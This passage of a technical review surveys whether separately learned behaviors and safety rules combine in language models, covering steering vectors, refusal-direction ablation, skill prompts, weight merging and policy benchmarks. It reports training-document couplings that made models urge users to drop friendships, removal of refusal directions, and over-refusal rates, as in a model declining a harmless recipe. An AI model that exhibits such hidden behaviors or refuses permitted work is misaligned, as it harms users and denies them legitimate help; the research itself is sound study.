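Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, got a similar result with a different method. He tested seven behaviors, including sycophancy, refusal and accepting correction, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. He steered each behavior at seven depths by adding a vector 20% as long as a typical activation, then measured the change in the probability of choosing answers that matched each of the other six behaviors. This gave 1,176 measurements.

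The cosine had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the change, so vectors with positive cosines tended to have positive effects on each other. But when Raj ignored the signs and compared the size of the cosine with the size of the change, the correlation was only 0.04, so the angle gave almost no information about how large a side effect would be. The second result matters more here because a near-perpendicular angle is usually meant as evidence that side effects will be small.

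Combining all the depths may have weakened this correlation. The average change was about 0.036 at the most sensitive depth, two to six times as large as at the others, regardless of the angles. Even so, the difference between depths is another reason not to rely on the cosine alone, because the same angle can go with a small effect at one layer and a larger one at another.

### Independence in later layers

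Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, showed that perpendicular directions can affect each other through the layers in between. They removed a direction from the activations instead of adding a vector. Removing a direction v of length 1 from an activation x gives x − (v·x)v, which leaves r·x unchanged at that layer for any direction r perpendicular to v.

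The next layer then computes its output from the altered activation. Suppose an activation contains 2 units of r and 4 units of v, and the next layer adds half a unit of r for every unit of v. That layer would normally raise r to 4, but if v is removed first, r stays at 2, even though the two directions are perpendicular.

The researchers found a similar effect in Gemma 2 2B. They computed the refusal direction from the difference of averages and trained a second refusal-related direction to be perpendicular to it. Removing either one weakened the other in later layers, measured by its cosine with the activation. This removal also shortens the activation slightly, but that alone would raise the cosine, so it can't explain the drop. Later layers in the image networks discussed earlier also mixed factors that were separate at the input.

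Wollschläger and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter condition called representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the activation's cosine with the other unchanged at every layer under study. They trained directions to meet this condition by penalizing changes in these cosines. They found refusal-related directions that hardly affected each other, so later layers don't inevitably mix separate directions.

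This is a better test than a single angle because it includes the effects of later layers. But it requires running the model with each direction removed, and it covers only the prompts, layers and directions tested. It also doesn't measure effects on a third behavior, such as politeness, which both directions can change even if they are independent of each other.

### Forecasting side effects from unsteered text

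Ong and colleagues tried to estimate what the later layers would do without running the steered model. Their method has two parts, both trained on only 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary answers per model. One is a linear map W, which predicts the activation four or five layers after the steering layer from the activation at the steering layer. The other is a set of linear probes, with one probe rⱼ for each behavior j at the later layer. The predicted effect of steering behavior i on behavior j is

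⟨Wvᵢ, rⱼ⟩,

the inner product of the transformed steering vector with the probe.

This formula can predict that steering behavior i affects behavior j differently from how steering j affects i, because it represents the steered behavior by a steering vector and the measured behavior by a probe. It estimates the sensitivity vector from the earlier example as Wᵀrⱼ for behavior j. With the vectors in that example, it would correctly predict that steering toward thoroughness makes the model admit uncertainty more, while steering toward admitting uncertainty makes it less thorough.

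The researchers tested the forecasts on behaviors whose effects they had left out, using only measured behaviors that the probes could recognize reliably. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for plain cosines. For the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the sign right 68 to 78% of the time, while always guessing the more common sign was right 50 to 58%.

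The forecasts are clearly better than cosines, but they leave much of the variation unexplained. They are also less useful for predicting how large an effect will be. Some behaviors change easily whatever the researcher steers, and ranking behaviors by how much they had changed in earlier tests identified the largest effects better than the forecasting method did. But those tests require steering the model, so the ranking isn't available before the first experiment.

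Replacing the predicted shift in activations with the shift measured during steering improved the forecasts only slightly, so the map W doesn't seem to be the main source of error. Ong and colleagues blame the probes. Another possible cause is that the layers after the probes change the behavior further.

### Intended effects and side effects

Studies of successful combinations and studies of side effects measured different things. Kang and colleagues counted their conciseness steering as a success if the answer was shorter and still relevant. In Gemma-3-4B, Ong and colleagues found that steering toward minimal answers also lowered initiative by 0.90 points and the use of examples by 0.92. Both results could hold for the same steering vector, because a short, relevant answer can contain fewer examples.

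The choice of behaviors matters too. Language changes the form of an answer more than its content, and psychologists designed the Big Five to describe largely separate aspects of personality. Ong's list includes many related behaviors, such as initiative and depth of explanation, which are likely to change together. A random pair from such a list is a harder test than two behaviors chosen because they seem unrelated.

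A combination of behaviors can also work even when side effects are common. Three behaviors have six possible side effects on one another. If each had a 33 to 50% chance of being significant, independently of the rest, three randomly chosen behaviors would have no significant side effects only 2 to 9% of the time. But a typical side effect of 0.20 to 0.25 points is small compared with a strong intended change, so all three behaviors could still change as planned.

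Perpendicular steering vectors help control the intended changes, because adjusting one vector's strength changes only the coordinate along that vector at the steering layer. They do much less to prevent side effects on behaviors that have no vector in the sum, because those effects depend on how later layers respond to the sum.

Raj's results show how easily such effects can go unnoticed. He chose steering strengths to keep losses on three standard benchmarks within 3 percentage points. On a grade-school math test that he hadn't used to choose them, accuracy fell by an average of 10 points, although the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases.

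## Behaviors learned separately and used together

Steering vectors change a model while it runs, but developers more often add a behavior by training. Ideally, they could train each behavior separately, store it, and combine the stored behaviors as needed. Researchers have tried this by storing each behavior either as a block of learned vectors that goes into the prompt or as a change to the model's weights.

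### Two skills in one prompt

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tests whether two skills work together when they were trained separately. Each skill is a soft prompt, a block of 20 learned vectors in the prompt that enter the model like those of ordinary tokens but don't correspond to any word. Training adjusts these vectors until the model performs a task, while the model's own weights stay frozen.

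Six of the skills transform strings of eight digits. Suppose skill A moves the first digit to the end and skill B swaps the digits in each neighboring pair. A turns 26647378 into 66473782, and B turns that into 66747328. In the one-call test, the prompt contains block A, block B and the input, and the model has to output 66747328 directly. In the two-call test, the model first outputs 66473782 using block A, and then receives that string with block B. Six other skills edit a record with a name, a city and a total, for example by writing the surname first or doubling the total. The researchers specified the skills and their order, so the model only had to carry them out.

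| Task and model | One call | Two calls |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.4% | 100% |
| Digits, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.3% | 99.9% |
| Digits, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 88.2% |
| Digits, Gemma-3-1B | 2.7% | 100% |
| Records, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7.6% | 100% |
| Records, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.1% | 100% |
| Records, Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 99.0% |

The figures are averages over 27 ordered pairs of digit skills and 20 to 30 ordered pairs of record edits. The 88.2% is low mainly because one skill failed to train in one of three runs. Without that run, the figure is 98.1%.

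Two calls give the model more computation and a written intermediate result, so the comparison isn't equal. The two-call scores still show that the model can apply each skill, including B to the output of A, but it fails when it has to do both in one call.

The errors don't suggest a common cause. With digits, most outputs matched neither A alone nor B alone. The output matched B alone in 8.5 to 12.0% of cases and A alone in 0.8 to 4.6%. With records, the first edit appeared in 60 to 72% of outputs and the second in 10 to 30%.

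### Position, length and norm

One possible explanation is that block B pushes block A away from the input. To test this, the researchers left an empty gap of 20 positions between a digit skill and its input. The skill's effect was present in at least 80% of outputs without the gap, but adding the gap reduced this to below 20% in 63 of 66 trained copies of the skills. Distance alone can therefore disable a skill, although ordinary prompts don't contain such gaps.

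The researchers then retrained the skills with random vectors or neutral text inserted into half of the training prompts. In the smallest Qwen model, all 18 copies now kept working after 20 random vectors. But when another learned skill followed, A's effect still fell below 20% in 73 of 81 cases, and the median one-call accuracy was 0.3%.

A learned block might also do more damage than a random one because its vectors are longer. To check, the researchers replaced block B with a random block that had the same number of vectors and the same norms (lengths). In 25 of 27 pairs in the 0.5B model and 23 in the 1.5B model, A usually still worked with the random block but not with the learned one. The number of vectors and their norms therefore can't explain the failures in these two models. Only 9 pairs in Gemma and 12 in the 7B model showed the same pattern, mostly because the random block disrupted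 A too.

The study does not measure orthogonality, so it can't show whether skills with perpendicular vectors would combine better. Random directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular to almost any given vector, yet before the retraining, random blocks with matched norms removed A's effect in 52 of 81 cases in the smallest model. This suggests that blocks of nearly perpendicular vectors can still interfere with each other.

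The researchers also looked for a cause inside the models by copying activations from a prompt where A worked into one where it failed. This raised accuracy by at least 10 points in 19 of 30 cases in the three smaller models. But the best place to copy the activations differed between cases, and no single layer, position or small set of attention heads explained the failures.

### Skills that work only with familiar partners

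The same digit skills did combine with operations they had been trained alongside. The base models could already perform seven simple operations, such as sorting and reversing, and the researchers had trained each skill alongside six of them. When a prompt combined a skill with one of these six, median accuracy was 100% in every model, whichever came first. Having two operations in one prompt is therefore not a problem in itself.

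The researchers next retrained the skills alongside other learned skills, whose blocks they kept frozen. They tested each retrained skill with the same partner blocks, with newly trained blocks for the same operations, and with blocks for operations they had left out.

| Partner in the test | Median accuracy, 0.5B | Median accuracy, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Same block as in training | 98.0% | 95.3% |
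| New block for the same operation | 12.7% | 0.5% |
| Block for an operation left out of training | 0% | 0% |

Every new block was at least 90% accurate on its own. The retrained skills had mostly learned to work with particular vectors rather than with the operations those vectors perform. A developer who replaced one skill with an equally good version could therefore break every skill trained alongside it. The researchers added the replacement test after seeing earlier results, and the test covers only two models and one training method.

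Another comparison supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained a new block to reverse digits, which the 1.5B model could already do, and the new block was 100% accurate on its own. When the model's own reversing operation followed a skill, the skill's effect appeared in at least 96.9% of outputs. When the new block followed instead, the effect fell below 20% for 16 of 18 copies. Both versions reverse digits, but the skills had been trained only with the model's own version.

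The researchers could repair a failing pair by training one of its blocks further on examples of the combination. After training on only eight such examples, the repaired block largely lost its original skill, and its median accuracy when used alone was between 0.9 and 23.0%. Adding eight examples of the original task kept that accuracy between 88.9 and 99.0%. With 64 examples of each kind, repairing the second block brought 20 to 27 of the 27 pairs to at least 90% accuracy in each of the three smaller models.

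These repairs did not transfer to new partners. In the smallest model, the researchers repaired a skill using 256 examples for each of several partners. The skill then reached 90.4% with those partners and 10.4% with a partner left out of the repair, compared with 5.7% before repair. If this holds for larger collections, twenty skills might need separate repairs for up to 380 ordered pairs.

Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) reported more success with the same kind of storage in *Skill Neologisms*. They separately trained one skill that moves the last digit to the front and another that replaces even digits with 1 and odd digits with 0. The two skills worked together without joint training and did better than a prompt with up to 200 worked examples.

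The order of these two skills doesn't affect the answer, since 472 becomes 110 either way, so Berthon and colleagues reported combined scores for both orders. *When Skills Fail to Compose* repeated the test and scored each order separately. Accuracy was 12.5 to 13.6% with the shift first and 44.0 to 89.8% with the shift second. Its combined scores agreed with the published ones, so the original result holds as an average, but composition mostly fails when the shift comes first.

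Berthon and colleagues also tested the skills with a known operation left out of their training. Skills trained in combinations of up to three operations were 72% and 85% accurate on average with the new operation, compared with 46% and 36% for skills trained alone. Variety in training therefore helped, as it did in the image experiments. Blocks much longer than 20 vectors did worse on new combinations, possibly because they overfit the training examples.

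In a language test, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was trained on two forms of argument, modus ponens (inferring Q from P and "if P then Q") and the statistical syllogism (drawing a conclusion about one member of a group from what is true of most members). With both blocks in the prompt, the model usually produced a short text containing both arguments. The test covered only one pair of skills, but it suggests that combinations can work outside digit tasks. It may also be easier than the digit tasks, because a text can contain the two arguments in separate sentences, while the second digit skill has to act on the result of the first.

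Tests of written instructions in *When Skills Fail to Compose* fit this explanation. For record edits in the 7B model, the researchers replaced the learned blocks with short documents describing each edit. One call did about as well as two in 16 of the 18 pairs whose edits affected different fields, but it did worse in all six pairs where both edits changed the total, so that their order mattered. The learned blocks, however, failed even when the edits affected different fields, so changing separate parts of the output was not enough to make them work together.

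### Adding changes to the weights

Ordinary fine-tuning stores a behavior in the weights instead of the prompt. If θ₀ is a model's original weights and θ is its weights after training on a task, the difference τ = θ − θ₀ is the task vector. Task arithmetic adds several task vectors to the original weights with the aim of making one model that can do all the tasks.

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, define the ideal case, which they call weight disentanglement. Let Dₜ be the set of inputs that belong to task t, and let αₜ be the strength at which we add its task vector. The merged model's output f must then split into

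f(x; θ₀ + Σ αₜτₜ) = g₀(x) + Σ gₜ(x; αₜτₜ),

where gₜ is zero for inputs outside Dₜ, and g₀ is zero for inputs that belong to any of the tasks. Suppose one task is recognizing traffic signs and the other is classifying satellite photographs. On a traffic sign, only the traffic-sign term is left, so adding the satellite vector must not change the answer.

The definition of disentanglement assumes that no input belongs to two tasks. It describes how behaviors can avoid interfering with each other, but not what should happen when two behaviors apply to the same input. A perfectly disentangled model could therefore still have no correct response to a request that falls under two safety rules.

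The method works fairly well for separate tasks. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added the vectors for eight image classification tasks to CLIP ViT-L/14, which raised its average accuracy from 64.4% to 85.1%. This was 88.8% of the accuracy of eight separately trained models. Training a linear approximation of the network instead brought the merged accuracy to 88.5%. Disentanglement was strong near the original weights and broke down for strengths above 1. Networks with random weights didn't have it, so it must develop during pretraining. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* describes how it develops as still an open question.

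Personality traits are a harder case because every trait can affect every reply. Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, made task vectors for high and low levels of the Big Five traits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When they added one vector at a time, its strength correlated above 0.9 with the model's score on a personality questionnaire. When they merged vectors for all five traits, the average correlation was between 0.58 and 0.65, depending on the merging method, compared with 0.83 for written prompts. Part of the drop may come from the narrower range of strengths in the merged models. Sun and colleagues used at most 0.4 per trait because the models followed instructions less well when the strengths added up to more than 2.

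### Whether perpendicular weight changes merge cleanly

Task vectors can interfere even when they are perpendicular to each other, just as steering vectors can. For small changes to the weights, the effect of a task vector on an output is approximately its inner product with the output's gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each weight. To keep task A's outputs unchanged, task B's vector therefore has to be perpendicular to the gradients for task A's inputs rather than to task A's vector.

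Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, attribute clean merging to a model's use of different internal features for different tasks. They prove that, under the same approximation, tasks do not interfere in such a model, and the weight vectors for different tasks' features are perpendicular. They caution that the right angles result from the separate features and do not directly cause clean merging. In a pretrained CLIP model, they found that the angles between weight vectors clustered around 90 degrees, but the angles between random vectors with that many dimensions would too.

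They still found it useful to encourage right angles. Their method, OrthoReg, adds a penalty during fine-tuning that is lowest when the columns of each weight change are perpendicular and have length 1. It improved merged accuracy in every setup they tested. Adding it to ordinary fine-tuning of ViT-L/14 raised accuracy on the eight tasks from 84.07% to 88.23%. In a smaller model, the task vectors also became more nearly perpendicular to one another.

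This is the best evidence that orthogonality helps merging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the angle, because the penalty also limits the size of the weight changes. Liu and colleagues list this as a second way the penalty reduces interference. They also emphasize that the merged model's accuracy rose from 89.19% to 100.08% of the accuracy of separately trained models. The merged model did improve, but part of that rise occurred because the separately trained models got worse. The ratios imply that their accuracy fell from about 94% to about 88%.

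Their proof also has a gap, because it assumes that the gradient for a typical input points along its task's vector, in which case a perpendicular vector would do no harm. But in the linear approximation, a task vector is a weighted sum of gradients from many training examples, so it can align poorly with the gradient for an individual input. For example, the sum of 100 perpendicular vectors of equal length has a cosine of only 0.1 with each of them.

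LoRA is a common method that stores each weight change, called an adapter, as a product of two much smaller matrices. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) reports that accuracy after merging rises as the adapters become more nearly perpendicular. According to *LoRI* (2025), nearly perpendicular adapters should interfere only negligibly with each other. But two ways of merging the same adapters gave different amounts of interference, so interference didn't depend only on the angle between adapters.

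Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, tested exact orthogonality in the image generator SDXL. They assigned each coordinate of a layer's output to at most one adapter and scaled up the values each adapter kept. For example, if two adapters would add (3, 1, 2, 4) and (2, 5, 1, 3), the method might add (6, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 6) instead, which reduces the inner product from 25 to 0.

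Zhang and colleagues trained adapters for 30 concepts and asked five people which images showed both concepts better. The participants preferred plain addition to the orthogonal method in 81.3% of comparisons. However, the orthogonal method drops half of the coordinates, which lowers image quality by itself, so a fairer comparison is with a control that drops the same share at random without making the adapters orthogonal. The orthogonal method won only 52.7% of those comparisons. The researchers conclude that orthogonality alone may not be enough to combine concepts, although the adapters' outputs are orthogonal only where they are added, and later layers can still mix them.

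*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026) tested whether interference causes merging to fail, using language models fine-tuned on tasks such as mathematics, code and safety. It measured interference as the difference between the activation after adding both task vectors and the activation predicted by summing their separate effects. Suppose one coordinate is 1 in the original model, 3 after adding task vector A, 4 after adding B, and 7 after adding both. The separate changes are 2 and 3, which predict 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, so the interference is 1.

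Zhu then took merged models whose performance had collapsed and removed this interference, in effect changing the 7 back to 6. In the 1.5B model, removing it near the output did not change the collapsed score on code. In a 7B model, removing it recovered at most 4% of the lost performance. The separate changes were enough to cause the collapse even when they added together perfectly. This result, which concerns sums of weight changes rather than sums of concepts, shows that additive activations don't guarantee a working combination.

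Measured interference was also a poor predictor of which merging method worked best. In the smaller model, the method with the most interference preserved behavior best, and in the 7B model, interference barely differed between methods. Comparing the merged model's activations with those of the separately trained models ranked the methods correctly at both sizes. The cosine between task vectors predicted interference only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.25 on nine new pairs of tasks.

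### Behaviors linked through training documents

Behaviors can also combine when no one intends them to. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) first trained language models on documents about invented characters who each had two unrelated behaviors. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers that showed only one behavior, such as the rubber-duck style.

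After this second step, the other behavior appeared in 23 to 93% of answers to questions designed to bring it out, across three characters and two models. For example, a model trained to explain science like a rubber duck began urging users to let their friendships lapse. Neither step had this effect alone. The effect was also fairly specific to the behavior described in the documents. In Qwen3.5-9B, training on that behavior brought out the other one in 49 to 93% of answers, while training on a similar behavior that wasn't in the documents, such as explaining science like a teacher, did so in at most 10%.

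The researchers then linked three behaviors in a chain. One set of documents described characters with behaviors A and B, and another described different characters with B and C. For Ducky, A was the rubber-duck style, B was discouraging friendships and C was recommending whisky. The researchers used a language model to check that no document mentioned A and C together. After fine-tuning on A alone, C appeared in 100%, 71% and 64% of answers for the three characters. C never appeared when the researchers used only the documents or only the fine-tuning.

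These comparisons show that the documents were necessary, but not that B linked A to C. Testing that would require two sets of documents with no behavior in common. If B was the link, the result resembles transitive equivalence, where some networks learned to match A with C after seeing A matched with B and B with C. Matching A with C was the correct generalization in that task, but the generalization here produces a behavior that no one asked for.

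Such a link is hard to find by testing the model before fine-tuning, because neither behavior shows up then, or by reading the documents one at a time, because A and C never occur in the same one. The linked behavior can also appear without fine-tuning. When Hahm and colleagues instructed a model trained on the documents to show the first behavior, the second appeared in 45 to 56% of answers, and steering could also bring it out. Training the model to unlearn the second behavior in advance can prevent this, but only if the developer knows which behavior to remove.

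## Safety rules applied in combination

In the digit experiments, learned blocks of vectors mostly failed when the prompt also contained a second, separately trained block. *MOSAIC* stores safety rules in the same kind of block and gets nearly perfect results with four blocks at once. The main difference is that *MOSAIC* trains the blocks together.

### Learned tokens for each rule

The rules cover five topics: addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex. Mainstream models answer the test requests by default, but a developer might want to block some of these topics, for example for minors. Each rule is a block of two or five learned vectors, called control tokens. The developer switches a rule on by placing its block before the request. A rule with five tokens has about 20,000 numbers, compared with 33.6 million for ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA adapters.

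Each training example combines a request with a set of active rules. If one of these rules covers the request, the model has to give a fixed refusal. Otherwise it should answer as usual. The main risk is over-refusal, since a model can easily learn to refuse whenever it sees control tokens. To prevent this, the researchers run the frozen model on the same request without the control tokens and record the probability p(w) of each possible next word w. With the control tokens in place, the probability is q(w). For allowed requests, they add the KL divergence between the two to the training loss:

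Σ p(w) ln(p(w) / q(w)).

Suppose the model normally begins its answer with "Sure" 90% of the time and "Sorry" 10% of the time. The penalty is 0.37 if the control tokens change this to 50% each, and zero if they leave it unchanged.

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, with GPT-5 as the judge. The first number in each cell is the percentage of forbidden requests the model refused, and the second is the percentage of allowed requests it refused.

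| Active rules | Written instructions | Ordinary fine-tuning | Five control tokens per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7 / 10.2 | 99.4 / 7.3 | 99.8 / 4.3 |
| 2 | 62.0 / 13.6 | 99.5 / 6.6 | 99.8 / 4.3 |
| 3 | 51.7 / 11.2 | 98.3 / 6.3 | 100.0 / 2.0 |
| 4 | 44.5 / 13.9 | 98.9 / 6.1 | 100.0 / 1.8 |

Written instructions became much less reliable as the list of forbidden topics grew. Models trained with ordinary fine-tuning refused forbidden requests almost as reliably as models using the control tokens, so the tokens' main advantages are that they cause fewer mistaken refusals, are small, and can be switched on and off without retraining. Mistaken refusals with the tokens became less common as more rules became active, perhaps partly because fewer permitted sensitive topics remained.

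Training on combinations seems to account for most of the success with several rules. When the researchers trained each rule's tokens separately, correct refusals appear to have fallen to about 50% with two active rules and 33% with three. One would expect these rates if only one active rule worked at a time, and the researchers suggest that one block can dominate the others.

The tests don't show whether the method works for combinations missing from training. The test requests were new, but training covered combinations of every size, and five topics have only 31 non-empty subsets, so training may have included them all. The researchers also added new rules later while keeping the old tokens fixed. The rate of correct refusals stayed above 99%, but again they did not report testing a combination left out of training.

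The test also uses the easiest kind of combined rule, "A or B", in which the model should refuse if any active rule covers the request. Of the four earlier examples, only this one extended correctly by addition. No rule makes an exception to another. Each request has only one topic label, so the test varies which rules are active but doesn't check requests that break two rules at once. The researchers didn't measure angles between the tokens or between the activations those tokens produce, so the results are not evidence for or against a role for separation.

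### Combining concepts with explicit logic

Another approach uses a network to recognize the concepts and ordinary program code to combine them. In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) did this with 23 concepts, such as making a threat, building trust and taxation. For each concept, they asked a language model to revise short texts while thinking about that concept, and recorded the outputs of its attention heads in the middle and later layers. They then trained a small recurrent network to recognize the concepts from about 300 samples of each. Each training example had only one concept label, so they didn't need to collect data for each combination.

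The rules are formulas that can use "and", "or" and "not". The rule for tax scams applies when a threat and taxation have both appeared in the conversation. The rule for phishing requires the concept of creating content and at least one of three others: telling someone to click on something, telling them to provide something, or personal information.

The researchers used simulated conversations to test nine kinds of misuse in Mistral-7B, along with 500 harmless conversations on closely related subjects for each kind. The rules averaged 96% balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on harmful and harmless conversations), compared with 92% for a classifier trained directly on the misuse conversations. For phishing, that classifier wrongly flagged 35% of the harmless conversations, while the rules flagged almost none.

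This is good evidence for the reading claim from the first section, because the detector learned each concept alone and then found several in the same conversation. However, the researchers set the detection thresholds using 50 misuse conversations of each kind, so they had tuned the system on the combinations it had to detect. The rules also only require each concept to appear somewhere in the conversation. The detector found several concepts in a single token in 54% of conversations, but this figure includes detections whether or not they were correct. The rules raised false alarms on 8.8% of ordinary chats from the UltraChat collection, a much higher rate than on the harmless conversations written for the test.

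Because program code applies the rule, the network can't learn the wrong one. If the detector finds the concepts correctly, all four rules in the earlier example give the right decision, including "exactly one". But none of the nine rules in the study uses "not", which an exception needs. Exceptions also make some detection errors more dangerous, because if the detector wrongly finds a verified clinician, the program switches off the rule about drug doses. A list of concepts doesn't record who the clinician is, so a patient who quotes a doctor might qualify for the exception.

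As with linear probes, the detector's accuracy doesn't show that the concepts have perpendicular directions.

### Separate refusal directions with similar effects

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared eleven categories of refusal and non-compliance, including safety refusals, responses to incomplete requests, and over-refusal. They found that the categories had geometrically distinct directions, but that steering along any of these directions produced nearly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused.

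For example, suppose unsafe medical requests shift the activation by (1, 0) and unsafe financial requests by (0, 1), and a later layer refuses when the two coordinates add up to more than ½. The directions are perpendicular, so their cosine is zero, but adding either one has the same effect on refusal. A developer who added (0.3, 0) to make the model stricter about medicine would also make it refuse a harmless financial question at (0, 0.3), because the coordinates would then add up to 0.6. This may be one reason cosines to a refusal direction predicted side effects so poorly.

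*LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* reports that directions for harmfulness may vary by risk category, while refusal directions are more consistent. Steering along the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, but steering along the refusal direction tended to make them refuse without changing their judgment of harmfulness. A model may therefore distinguish several kinds of harm but refuse them all through much the same mechanism. A forum post, *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell*, describes two orthogonal directions for two categories of harm, but notes that its evidence can't yet prove that the two have different causes.

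Wollschläger and colleagues found refusal-related directions that hardly affected each other, but they trained the directions to have that property, and directions estimated from categories of harm may not have it. A shared refusal mechanism works well for rules that only add reasons to refuse, since any one rule can trigger a refusal. But an exception has to cancel refusal for one topic without weakening it for others, which is hard to do by steering a single shared mechanism.

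### Exceptions in written policies

Developers often give a model its rules as text. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models apply such policies to 1,000 conversations in ten areas, including privacy, fraud and academic integrity. The model reads a policy and a conversation between a user and a chatbot, then has to list exactly which rules the chatbot violated.

Each conversation comes with three policies. The first has about 16 independent rules, some of which are on the same topic as the conversation but don't apply to it. The second, with about 29 rules in total, adds exceptions, which can waive a violated rule, and conditions, which can turn acceptable behavior into a violation. The third, with about 33 rules, has the same kind of structure but uses an invented framework with unfamiliar terms.

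In one example, a rule requires the chatbot to make clear that its guidance isn't legal advice. Under an exception, if the user faces a deadline and pressure from an editor, the chatbot must instead tell them to stop compiling data until they have formal legal clearance.

The table gives the percentage of cases in which a model identified exactly the right set of violations.

| Model and test | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | Invented framework |
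|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, whole policy | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

Part of the drop between the first two columns comes from the scoring rather than from a failure to handle interacting rules. An answer counts only if it is right about every rule, which is harder with more rules. If GPT-5.5's errors on different rules were independent, its scores of 54.0% on 16 rules and 35.3% on 29 would both correspond to an error rate of about 4% per rule, and its score on the invented framework to about 6%. For GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, a model designed to apply custom policies, the estimate rises from about 6% to 13% when the policy adds exceptions and conditions, so these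 do seem to make the rules harder for it to apply.

Exceptions are also harder than other rules for most models. They make up about a fifth of the rules in the second kind of policy but are the largest source of errors there. A common mistake is to apply an exception because one phrase in the conversation fits it and miss details that rule it out.

In the one-rule version, the model judges a single rule, and the prompt already includes the relevant parts of the policy. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B improved from 2.0% to 42.3% on policies with exceptions and conditions, and GPT-5.5 did slightly better on such policies than on independent rules. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from finding and combining the relevant rules rather than understanding each one. The invented framework remained hard for both models.

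Working in steps also helped, as it did when models applied two digit skills in separate calls. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to the highest setting improved its score on a more lenient matching measure by 5.5 points on policies with exceptions and conditions and by 14.5 points on the invented framework. Its score on independent rules changed little. On a smaller sample, running Claude Opus 4.7 in the agent program Claude Code raised its exact-match rate on policies with exceptions and conditions from 33.3% to 41.1%.

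These scores date from June 2026, and newer models may do better. Zhang and colleagues have no human results for comparison. Language models wrote and labeled the rules, and experts checked samples. If a random 1% of the labels were wrong, even a perfect model would match every label for only about 75% of policies with exceptions and conditions.

The researchers wrote new policies for the benchmark, so the models had probably never seen most of these combinations of rules. But their training data isn't public, so it's impossible to check which combinations were missing. The tests also cover only the models' answers, not their internal representations.

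### Hazards that come from a combination

Some requests are dangerous only because of how their parts combine. *SAGE-Eval* (Chen, Davidson and Lake, 2025) tests whether models apply well-established safety facts in new situations. In one example, a parent is thinking of packing melon balls for a 10-month-old's lunch and asks what else to include. Melon balls are fine for most people, and lunch is fine for a baby, but melon balls in a baby's lunch are a choking hazard. This has the form of the "only A and B" rule. The benchmark has 104 safety facts, with about 100 prompts for each.

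*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) used these prompts to test a training method. A frozen copy of the model receives the prompt and the relevant safety fact. The model in training receives only the prompt and writes an answer. The copy then scores each token of that answer, and training moves the model toward tokens to which the copy gives a high probability.

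The researchers trained on some subject areas and tested on others. For each fact, they measured the share of prompts on which the model gave the right warning. They then counted how many facts reached each of several thresholds and averaged the counts. The method scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning on the copy's answers in two of three small models and matched it in the third.

The new method also caused some over-refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, lowering its score on harmless prompts from 0.89 to 0.81. The other two models, Qwen3-4B and gpt-oss-20b, stayed at or above their original scores on these prompts. In an example from the paper, the trained Qwen model refuses to suggest a recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old, although the copy's instructions were to answer helpfully and include the warning.

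Han and colleagues found that a habit of bringing up safety facts can transfer to new subjects. They didn't test new combinations of separately learned rules. Their method assumes the model already knows the facts and trains it to use them without a reminder.

*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) pairs images with texts that are harmless separately but hazardous together. The household chemicals from the earlier example would fit this design if a photo showed one product and the question named the other. After early trials with GPT-4V, the researchers identified three abilities that such cases require: integrating the image with the text, knowing the relevant facts and norms, and reasoning about the consequences. A model that lacks any one of these can fail. If it doesn't know that the two chemicals react, for example, its failure isn't evidence that it can't combine concepts.

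### Turning safety codes into programs

Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026) avoid some of these problems in *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* by turning each written rule into a small program. Their system, GUARDEN, uses GPT-5.4 to break a rule into simple checks, such as whether one object is near another, and connect them with "and", "or" and "not". Another step scores the result and requests corrections. For each image, Gemma 4 26B and several image tools identify the relevant objects, text and relations, and the program then computes the verdict.

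A change in British advertising rules shows how the system represents an exception. Before October 2022, a gambling advertisement broke the rule if it appealed more to children than to adults. The new rule forbids any strong appeal to children unless the advertiser has taken mitigating steps. The program for the new rule checks whether a character, the text or the whole advertisement has this appeal, and adds the condition "and not mitigating steps". Under the new rule, the system's verdict on a real casino advertisement with a cartoon mascot changed from allowed to forbidden, in line with the official rulings. But this is a single case and the exception didn't apply, so it doesn't show whether the system can correctly waive a violation.

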